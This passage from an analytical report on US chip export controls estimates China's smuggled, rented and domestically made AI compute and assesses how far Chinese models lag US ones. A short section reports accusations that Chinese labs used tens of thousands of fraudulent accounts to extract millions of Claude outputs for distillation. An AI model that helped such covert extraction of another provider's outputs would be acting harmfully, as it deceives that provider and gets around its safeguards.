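Both methods depend on numbers that nobody knows well. For example, Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents chips to Alibaba and other Chinese firms, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of them in an audit in late 2025. Those 50,000 alone make up nearly 40% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of allegations, though Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China. Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of the chips, as Grunewald reports, and Megaspeed denies smuggling.

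Other cases are harder to explain innocently. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling. A Bangkok company in that case reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Running those servers would have required over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total.

ChinaTalk used a similar method to reach its lower figure of 452,000 H100e. It extended a 2024 estimate by the Center for a New American Security, and Epoch AI borrowed the market model behind that estimate, so the two totals are not fully independent. They differ mostly because they make different assumptions about which chips were smuggled. For 2025, ChinaTalk estimates 216,000 smuggled chips and Epoch AI estimates 280,000. Epoch AI's chips average 1.7 H100e each, compared with 1.4 for ChinaTalk's, because Epoch AI assumes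 that about half were Blackwells.

The highest estimate, over 1.5 gigawatts, is from the research firm SemiAnalysis. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) bases it on a proprietary model that tracks the production and destination of every AI chip, which outsiders can't check. The estimate excludes chips like the H20 that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts the figure into up to 1.5 million chips, but that leaves no power for cooling. One million chips is more plausible, and at Epoch AI's mix for 2025 would be about 1.7 million H100e, just above the top of Epoch AI's range. But the SemiAnalysis figure was published in November 2026, so it may include most of a year that Epoch AI's does not.

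Trade statistics give some support to a higher number. China records imports by where they were made, while Taiwan records exports by where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures. Nanos and colleagues found that China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports to China. These figures include ordinary servers, but the servers passing through Malaysia and Indonesia had average prices of $350,000 to $450,000, which suggests they were AI servers. Nanos and colleagues put the value visible in public data for 2026 at $11 billion or more. At the prices in the Super Micro case, that would buy about 620,000 H100e, nearly as much as Epoch AI's median estimate for the previous two years combined.

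| Estimate | Route | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | Smuggling | 2024–2025 | 452,000 H100e |
| Epoch AI | Smuggling | 2024–2025 | 660,000 H100e (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| Patel and colleagues | Smuggling | Probably to November 2026 | Over 1.5 gigawatts, perhaps 1.7 million H100e |
| ChinaTalk | Renting abroad | In use at the time of the estimate | 1,026,000 H100e |

Stricter controls also encourage smuggling. While the United States blocked H20 sales between April and July 2025, smugglers brought over $1 billion worth of chips into China, according to the *Financial Times*. Epoch AI converts this to about 44,000 H100e. Legal H20 sales had delivered around 220,000 H100e in the year or so before the ban, so the smuggled chips nearly matched an average three months of those sales. Some of that smuggling would have happened without the ban.

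### Offshore subsidiaries and rented chips

A Chinese company can also own chips abroad through a subsidiary. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, states that such subsidiaries have needed licences since November 2023. Some had apparently obtained Blackwells without them. At the July hearing, Representative Bill Huizenga asked why the guidance let Chinese firms keep these chips, and Kessler replied that firms without a licence should report themselves. Part of the confusion about licences dates from May 2025, when BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) states that BIS left unclear which older requirements written into that rule still applied. ChinaTalk's breakdown of Chinese compute has no separate category for chips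 owned through overseas subsidiaries.

Chinese firms could rent computing power without relying on this ambiguity, because BIS had held since 2009 that providing it over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Of the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 through 2025, around 9 million were commercially available to rent, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese firms were renting the equivalent of about a ninth of those 9 million.

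### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. The rule aims to control remote access by requiring a licence for the chips, rather than by treating remote access itself as an export. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive. BIS will review applications case by case.

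"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in one data centre, or across several that operate as a single network, according to Morrison Foerster. About 570 chips at the January rule's performance ceiling would provide that much. A Chinese firm could in principle rent less than this from each of many unconnected data centres, but it would need more than a thousand data centres to replace a million H100e.

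A second part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is, because BIS sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. However, American companies are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have their chips made at TSMC (TechSpot, *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*).

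The largest exemption is for commercial recommender systems, the software that picks videos and products for users of social media and online shops. Several of China's main AI developers run such services, and chips that rank videos can often train AI models too. Enforcement will therefore depend on whether anyone can tell how the chips are used.

Before any penalties were imposed, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, according to Nanos and colleagues. If other customers buy or rent those chips, the world's compute stays the same and China's share falls, as with newly made chips in a shortage. But here China loses compute that its firms are already using. If it lost all of its rented chips, it would lose more than a third of its compute, by ChinaTalk's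 count. In Gan's model, permanently losing that proportion at the start of a takeoff causes a delay of about 2.6 months.

The actual loss will probably be smaller. BIS may grant licences, and Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, according to Nanos and colleagues. Data centres that already served Chinese firms have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence, so much of the rented compute was probably still in use in early December 2026.

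## How China replaces the chips and memory it cannot buy

If Chinese firms lost every chip they rent abroad, Huawei would need about 14 months to replace them at its 2026 rate of production. ChinaTalk puts the rented compute at about 1,026,000 H100e, and Epoch AI's 2026 study of Huawei's chip plans estimates that the company will produce about 880,000 H100e in 2026. Huawei makes around 80% of China's domestic AI compute, so all Chinese chip companies together should add about 1.1 million H100e that year. That would increase the 2.8 million H100e available to Chinese firms by about 40%. The world's stock will more than triple over the same year if it follows the recent trend.

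Chinese developers could keep growing with domestic production alone, but their share of the world's compute would fall. They also try to get more from the chips they have by linking many weak chips together, adapting software written for Nvidia's chips and designing models that need less computation.

### Logic chips

The number of transistors on a logic die largely determines how fast a chip can calculate. TSMC prints the smallest transistors with ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which export controls keep out of China. SMIC uses an older generation of machines and exposes the finest layers several times, which is slower and more error-prone. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects this twofold difference to last through 2030.

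Many of SMIC's chips also fail. In 2025 Epoch AI cited reports that fewer than half of its 7-nanometre chips worked, compared with 90% at TSMC. Huawei can design larger dies that do more work, but they are more likely to contain a defect. Its leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contains two dies of about 665 square millimetres. Many of these reportedly came from TSMC, from which Huawei bought wafers through a shell company. Huawei depends much more on SMIC for its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, and cut each die to about 400 square millimetres. The 950 is probably easier to make in bulk, but it has two thirds of the 910C's processing power and half of the H100's.

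### Memory

In 2026 memory limits Huawei's output more than logic does. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of HBM in the last months of 2024, before US controls took effect, and CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only starting to produce its own. Epoch AI estimated Huawei's output from how many chips each source of memory could support:

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
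|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, cheaper memory that is not HBM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM from CXMT and a smaller firm, XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Huawei designed the 950PR around the shortage. When an AI model reads a prompt, the chip does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it fetches from memory. When the model writes its answer, the chip fetches the model's parameters again and again, so slow memory limits its speed much more. Huawei therefore intends the 950PR for reading prompts and saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

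By these figures, over 40% of the compute Huawei makes in 2026 relies on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out before the year ends. Its estimates of smuggled memory are speculative because it inferred them from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory.

Replacing the foreign memory depends mostly on CXMT. Epoch AI uses a forecast that CXMT will increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. But *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) relays a Reuters report that only 20 to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E, the type of memory in Nvidia's H200, is usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. At those yields, CXMT needs roughly three times as many wafers as SK Hynix to make the same amount of memory. In testing, its HBM3E also performed more like the previous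 generation. CXMT still planned to begin limited production by the end of December 2026, because Chinese chip designers cannot get enough memory elsewhere. Huawei and three of its Chinese rivals raised their chip prices by 20 to 50% in September as memory costs rose.

### How a fourfold gap in chips becomes a 25-fold gap in compute

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce about 25 times as much AI computing power as Huawei in 2026. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million AI chips, equivalent to about 23 million H100s, and Huawei to make 1.5 million, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia would therefore make 3.9 times as many chips, and its average chip would be 6.6 times as powerful. Even at the ends of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges most favorable to Huawei, Huawei would produce only 6% as much computing power as Nvidia.

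The practical gap between Huawei and Nvidia depends on what their chips are used for. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors in July 2026 that about 16,000 Huawei chips matched 4,000 of Nvidia's. Ryan Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, finds this four-to-one ratio reasonable for running finished models, which depends heavily on memory speed. He estimates that Nvidia's GB300 generates text about three times as fast as Huawei's 950DT but trains models eight to ten times as fast as either the 950DT or Huawei's 910C. If those ratios held for everything the two companies make, the total gap would be about 12-fold for running models and about 35-fold for training them.

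### Why more memory will help less by 2028

Epoch AI also calculates what Huawei could produce with Chinese HBM alone. It splits the resulting gap with Nvidia into how much more usable HBM Nvidia has and how much more compute Nvidia's chips provide per gigabyte.

- In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte, for a total gap of nearly 200-fold.
- In 2028, it has 11 times as much HBM and 9 times as much compute per gigabyte, for a total gap of about 100-fold.

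Memory is by far the larger problem in 2026, but by 2028 weak chips contribute almost as much to the gap. In this scenario, Huawei produces about 1 million H100e in 2028, barely more than it makes in 2026 using foreign HBM and slower memory. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it could get at home, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia.

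In September 2026, Huawei moved up the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). The chip is now due in early 2027 and should be twice as powerful as the 950. Epoch AI had projected that Nvidia's best chip would be 17.5 times as powerful as Huawei's in 2027, so an on-time 960 would roughly halve that gap. According to Shilov (2026, *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*), a second version will have twice the expected performance in low-precision arithmetic, which is faster but less exact.

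*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that, even with the new schedule, Huawei will remain about four years behind Nvidia through 2030 in both chip performance and total production. A better design does not give Huawei the memory it needs to make the chips in quantity, and Peddie notes that Huawei admitted at the same event that it could not keep up with demand.

### What imported H200s would replace

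In December 2025 CFR projected, under assumptions it called very aggressive, that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Huawei would still produce only about 5%, 4% and 2% as much compute as Nvidia in those years. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, twice CFR's median assumption. Huawei seems to have made far more chips than most analysts expected, but both projections put its 2026 output at around 4% of Nvidia's.

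CFR also calculated that three million H200s would give China more compute in 2026 than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 counts as about one H100e, so three million would equal nearly three and a half years of Huawei's production at the 2026 rate. Such comparisons depend heavily on estimates of Chinese output. IFP estimated that one million H200s would equal about four times what China could make in 2026, but by Epoch AI's count they would equal only a little over a year of Huawei's production. The roughly 40,000 H200s that had reached China by November equaled less than three weeks of Huawei's production.

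### Linking weaker chips together

Frontier training runs use tens of thousands of chips, which spend part of their time waiting for data from one another. Nvidia links 72 chips in a rack so that any two can exchange data at full speed. Huawei links 384 chips in its CloudMatrix system and plans one with 8,192. Huawei cannot give every pair of chips a fast connection at that size, so engineers have to arrange the work so that the chips exchanging the most data are neighbours.

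Liao argues in *Huawei's Interconnect Bet* that how well Huawei connects its chips matters more than the performance of any single chip. Epoch AI agrees that Huawei competes best in large systems, but Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how well its largest design will work. According to 李 (2026), in *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场*, Huawei reports raising the share of theoretical computing power that a 100,000-chip cluster uses from 20% to 35%. That increase would provide as much extra computing power as adding 75% more chips.

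Huawei has deployed more than 1,000 of its 910C systems, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). At 384 chips each, these systems contain over 384,000 chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest Chinese sites. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate its capacity. They measured the cooling equipment on each building, calculated how much power it could support, and inferred which chips the building held from what Huawei was selling about four months before it opened.

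Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) concludes that the Horinger site runs about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together worth 81,000 H100 equivalents (90% interval 36,000 to 141,000). That is about 7% of the compute at the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Of the other Chinese sites examined, only two are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. The paper projects that Horinger will grow to 141,000 H100 equivalents by early 2028, an increase of about three quarters in a year and a half.

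Horinger uses about 170 megawatts for its computing equipment. According to Epoch AI's 2025 figures, Huawei's Ascend 910C does about half as many calculations per unit of energy as Nvidia's B200. China's plentiful electricity makes it practical to run such chips in large numbers, but it does not help Huawei make more of them.

### Moving software off Nvidia's platform

Most AI developers write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software for controlling its chips. To use Ascend chips, they have to move to CANN, Huawei's much younger equivalent, and often rewrite the low-level code that determines how fast a model runs. Developers have complained of crashes and poor documentation. Huawei has sent engineers to help its major customers, but when DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, the engineers could not get a training run to finish, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

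Over 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western chips. Export controls now give Chinese developers a reason to fix the problems in CANN, Huawei's software for programming its Ascend chips, and Huawei finds more faults to correct as large customers use it. Huawei also changed the Ascend 950's hardware to support the way programs written for Nvidia's CUDA divide their work, which should make those programs easier to adapt.

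China has made the most progress in replacing the chips used to run finished models. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash already handles substantial commercial traffic on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). During a two-hour period, prompts averaged about 98,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), and the model typically began its reply in 277 milliseconds. DeepSeek has published the code, so other Chinese firms can use it too.

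### Models that need less computation

Some of that speed comes from storing the results of processing text that DeepSeek expects to see again. DeepSeek could reuse these results for 97.2% of its input, according to *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. This raised the input each chip could handle from 26,000 to 930,000 tokens a second.

A model takes less computation to train if it uses only some of its parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned, for each token. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic chips. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion for each token. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so training on 35 trillion tokens took 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion, or about 10²⁵, operations. Using every parameter for each token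 would have taken 33 times as many.

Ryan Cunningham infers from Meituan's description of the chips' memory that the chips were probably similar to the Ascend 910B, and estimates that the final run took about 33 days. Meituan reports that it never had to go back to an earlier version of the model and repeat training. Chinese chips can therefore train a very large model, though not one that matches the frontier. Meituan has not disclosed how efficiently the chips did this.

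A stronger Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, probably needed a little over twice as much computation. Ryan Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could complete a run of that size in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146, while the same number of GB300s could theoretically do it in five. That many 950DTs would be about a sixth of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Developing a model may also take at least five times as much compute as the final run, because researchers first have to test designs and data. DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to reserve Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

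American developers can use most of these methods too, particularly when Chinese firms publish them. An efficiency method therefore helps China catch up only if American developers do not adopt it, or if it suits Ascend chips better than Nvidia's.

### Could China catch up after 2030?

A participant in the LessWrong discussion *serving llm on huawei cloudmatrix* gives China "a very serious chance" of overtaking the United States in compute after 2030, when China might have its own extreme ultraviolet machines and the United States, unlike China, might be short of electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) also suggests that expanding its power supply could help China narrow the AI gap.

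Huawei also plans to stack logic dies vertically, a method it calls LogicFolding. Two layers can hold nearly twice as many transistors in the same area and shorten the distances signals travel. Huawei first used the method in a 2026 phone chip and reports 54% more transistors per square millimetre. Export controls do not cover most of the tools for bonding two layers, so China can still buy them.

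Stacking AI chips is much harder than stacking phone chips because AI chips are larger and hotter. If 70% of phone dies work, then at the same rate of defects per square millimetre, only about 12% of 800-square-millimetre AI dies would work. A two-layer stack needs two good dies, so about half of the phone stacks would work but only about 1% of the AI stacks, before counting bonding failures. Huawei could improve these yields by testing dies before stacking them or by using smaller ones. It does not plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend chip until 2030.

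Nvidia reportedly plans to stack its own, denser dies in 2028. Epoch AI also tested an optimistic scenario in which China devotes 18 times as many wafers to HBM at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026. In that scenario, Huawei would produce roughly 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. That is many times its current output, but only 12 to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

That comparison counts all chips made, whether or not they are in use. If American data centres could not get enough electricity, some of Nvidia's chips would go to other countries or sit idle. A power shortage could therefore narrow the American lead in chips in use before Huawei caught up in production. But if a takeoff began before 2030, China would enter it with the weaker chips and limited memory supply it has now, or with whatever foreign compute it could still access.

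## Whether chip controls have widened the US lead in AI models

China has about a seventh as much compute as the United States, but its developers were an average of seven months behind from 2023 to the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. The gap ranged from four to 14 months over that period. Measurements from 2026 put it between about six weeks and eight months, depending on the tests. None of these measurements shows the lead growing steadily since the first chip controls of October 2022. The controls may still have worked, but nobody knows how good Chinese models would be without them.

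### How researchers measure the lag

Developers test their models on different benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks), so researchers have to put the results on one scale before comparing models. Epoch AI does this with item response theory, a method from school testing. For each benchmark, it estimates how capable a model must be to score 50% and how quickly scores rise with capability. It then gives each model the capability score that best predicts all its results. China's lag is the time since an American model first reached the score that China's best model has now.

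This lag grows by a month every month until a better Chinese model comes out. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.3 in July 2025, and neither Moonshot's November model nor DeepSeek's December model scored higher. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score in April, so the lag grew from three months in July to eight in December. The best American score rose from 147 to 154 between July and November. Comparing models on the day of a strong Chinese release therefore makes the lag look shorter than it usually is.

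The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, uses a simpler version of the same method. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading US models, level with OpenAI's GPT-5. On the tests DeepSeek chose to publish, it was only about two months behind.

The choice of tests explains most of that difference. On three mathematics contests, V4 Pro scored 96 or 97%, at most three points below OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Such tests can't distinguish between models that get nearly everything right. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can't tune a model to questions they have never seen, so the private tests probably measure the gap more accurately.

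CAISI is not neutral, because it is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls. When CAISI published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek, its parent agency, NIST, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates". But CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results, and its estimate is close to Epoch AI's average.

Stanford University's AI Index 2026 uses human preferences instead. On a website called Arena, people vote for the better of two models' answers. *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points, or 2.7%, in March 2026. In May 2023 the lead was over 300 points. The percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero. On the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means that people prefer the American model's answer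 about 56% of the time, compared with about 85% for a 300-point lead. Voters may struggle to tell two good answers apart, even when one model is much better at hard tasks.

Bloomberg Intelligence found a 6% difference in performance between US and Chinese models in June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October the difference was about 3%, according to the state-owned newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Score differences can shrink simply because both countries' models approach full marks, and they do not translate directly into months of lead.

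### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, produced the widest disagreement about the US lead. It beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in Arena's tests of building web pages, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that it had overturned the conventional view that Chinese models were six to eight months behind US ones, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

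In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated that K3 was about a month and a half behind the US frontier on Artificial Analysis's index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's, using preliminary scores for the latter. K3 is unusually strong at short coding problems and at agent tasks, in which a model works through several steps on its own, and these make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. It did worse on cyberattack skills. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5 (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

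The table also includes GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it matched an American model from six months earlier.

| Chinese model | Source of the scores | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best models, 2023–2025 | Epoch AI's index | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Tests chosen by DeepSeek | about 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | about 8 months |
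| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | about 6 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis's index | about 1.5 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Epoch AI's index, preliminary | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

All these lags depend on release dates, which have become a less reliable guide to what American laboratories can do. The Washington Post's *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test* reports that in 2026 US officials delayed the public release of the newest American models by several weeks because they were worried about hacking. In April, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners. In July, scaling01 projected from past trends that Chinese developers would match it between late December 2026 and March 2027, roughly nine to eleven months after its release. By this measure, China was further behind than comparisons with public models suggested.

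### What the controls can explain

To measure the controls' effect, researchers would have to compare China's models with the ones China would have built without the controls. They can't do this even roughly, because Epoch AI's record begins in 2023, after the first controls, and no comparable country was exempt from them.

Money could explain part of the lag. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, more than 23 times China's $12.4 billion, although those figures leave out state funding. Kyle Chan, a researcher who testified to Congress in April 2026, attributed Chinese laboratories' shortage of compute to export controls and also to limited capital, particularly at startups. Larger firms might have bought far more chips if they had been able to. The two million H200s that Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered by January would have cost about $54 billion at the prices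 they were offering. That is slightly more than Alibaba plans to invest in AI over three years, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, so some of the orders may not have been serious.

Domestic talent and American research have also helped Chinese developers keep up despite the controls. The number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and nearly all the researchers behind DeepSeek's main papers studied or trained in China. Chinese developers also learn from published American research and open models, and catching up is easier when someone else has already shown which methods work.

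Chinese firms also acquired a lot of hardware before the rules took effect or through gaps in them. Lennart Heim, in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), estimates that TSMC made about three million dies for Huawei through a front company, equivalent in computing power to around a million H100s. That is more computing power than Huawei is expected to produce in all of 2026. News of the December 2024 limits on high-bandwidth memory leaked that July, which gave Chinese firms months to stockpile it. Chinese models released since then partly reflect the hardware those firms could get before the controls tightened.

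A steady seven-month lag could therefore hide a large effect of the controls, offset by stockpiles and copying, or almost no effect.

### Copying through model outputs

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many prompts and trains its own model on the answers. The developer gets worked examples of good reasoning without doing the research that produced them. According to AskFuzz's *China's AI software boom shifts to digital employees*, Anthropic claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to make about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, reports that US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts also credit efficient methods for Chinese labs' progress. *America's "Adversarial Distillation"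 Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), a critique published by Fudan University, describes distillation as a widely accepted industry technique that American companies have recast as theft.

The number of exchanges does not show how much the Chinese models improved. The most direct evidence is one person's account of a delay to one model. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents* argues that distillation is clearly part of the explanation for K3 but nowhere near all of it, and notes that K3's preliminary Epoch score is exactly on the existing Chinese trend line.

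Distillation can shorten a lag, but it is much less useful for overtaking, because the developer needs a better model to copy. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own compute, talent and data from what they get from the United States, including smuggled chips and distillation. If the American contribution is large, Chinese progress would slow whenever American progress did. The measured lag doesn't show how large that contribution is.

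### Studies of how China responded

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, come closer to a causal test, although they measured activity around open-source software rather than model quality. They counted how often developers copied software projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in the weeks around four US policy events between August 2022 and December 2024. They then compared language-model projects with other projects, and Chinese activity with American activity.

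Copying of language-model projects rose by 0.143 copies per project per week in the Chinese group and by 0.012 in the American group, a difference of about one extra copy a week for every eight projects. Jin and colleagues consider this consistent with Chinese developers turning to software they can run and modify themselves when foreign supplies look uncertain.

Jin and colleagues claim only an association, and their evidence is weaker than the study's design suggests. They inferred each developer's country from the time of day the developer was active. If the times are in UTC, Europe's working day falls in the Chinese group. DeepSeek also released its V3 model about three weeks after the December 2024 controls, which could have increased activity by itself. One of the four events was the CHIPS and Science Act, which mainly subsidised American chipmaking.

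They also found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers published more on compressing models and using less compute, relative to Americans. They measured the number of these papers rather than their share of all AI papers, so general growth in Chinese research could explain some of the increase. They cite an earlier study by Han, Jiang and Mei that linked US restrictions to greater technological self-reliance in China.

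American patents rarely mention Chinese models, although researchers at American companies often use them in published papers. Jin and colleagues suspect that companies leave Chinese models out of patents for legal and political reasons. If so, patent counts understate how far those models have spread.

### The argument that controls take effect late

Heim argues that controls hurt an industry more than any single model. Even American companies spend only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models, so a country with a tenth as much compute can still train one good model if it concentrates its chips, but it will have fewer left for trying new ideas and serving customers. In July 2026 Moonshot suspended new subscriptions because it was short of compute, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*.

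Heim also expected a shortage of compute to limit how many Chinese companies could work at the frontier, but the evidence for this is weaker. CAISI (2025) noted that a growing number of Chinese developers were reaching China's own frontier. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American labs with a changing group of dozens in China.

The delay comes from the growth of training runs, because a chip shortage that hardly mattered for a small run could make a large one impossible. A frontier run used two chips in 2012 and hundreds of thousands by 2025. Heim estimates that matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, or about 70% of the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Heim also predicted that China would probably match American models in 2025, but it ended the year almost nine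 points behind on Epoch AI's index. The controls may have started to limit China's models earlier than Heim expected, or Heim may have overestimated Chinese developers for other reasons.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a stronger claim and describes two possible futures. In the first, the United States stops chip smuggling and the renting of chips abroad, restricts chipmaking tools further and suppresses distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones in 2028, and the lead is growing. In the second, the United States leaves these gaps open or loosens the controls. Chinese models stay within a few months of American ones, and China wins customers abroad with cheap, adequate models.

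Anthropic argues that a compute advantage compounds because it leads to better models, which speed up the next round of research, but it does not explain how it arrived at a lead of 12 to 24 months. Gan's takeoff equation gives a rough check. If two countries start a takeoff at the same time, with a research elasticity of 0.5, and learn nothing from each other, a 12-month lead requires about 6.5 times as much compute and a 24-month lead about 32 times as much. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China, which in Gan's equation produces a lead of about 16 months. An American head start would lengthen this lead, and copying would shorten it. The lower half of Anthropic's range looks plausible under these assumptions, but the upper end requires a much bigger compute advantage or a long head start.

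Anthropic would benefit from the policies it recommends. It competes with cheaper Chinese models, and it accuses their developers of copying its own.

### The argument that controls create a stronger rival

The opposing argument is that the controls help Huawei, because Chinese firms that cannot buy Nvidia's chips have to buy Huawei's. Those sales give Huawei more revenue to invest and more customers to help it improve. Nvidia has a financial interest in this argument because it loses sales under the controls.

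Anthropic replies that China began its main chip programmes years before the controls and is still far behind. Beijing also held back H20s and H200s after Washington allowed their sale, so Huawei might have had some protection even without an American ban. But Beijing acted partly because it feared a future American cutoff, so both sides can use the episode as evidence.

Jin and colleagues focus on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. These models become more attractive to a country that might lose access to foreign chips and services, and outside developers can then improve them. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress, also finds that China has organised its AI industry around open development and rapid deployment, while leading American laboratories concentrate on models that need enormous amounts of compute. Jin and colleagues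 cite a 2026 statement in which Nvidia and other companies argue that American leadership depends on widely used open models as well as frontier models and hardware. Nvidia profits when more companies run their own models, because those companies need chips.

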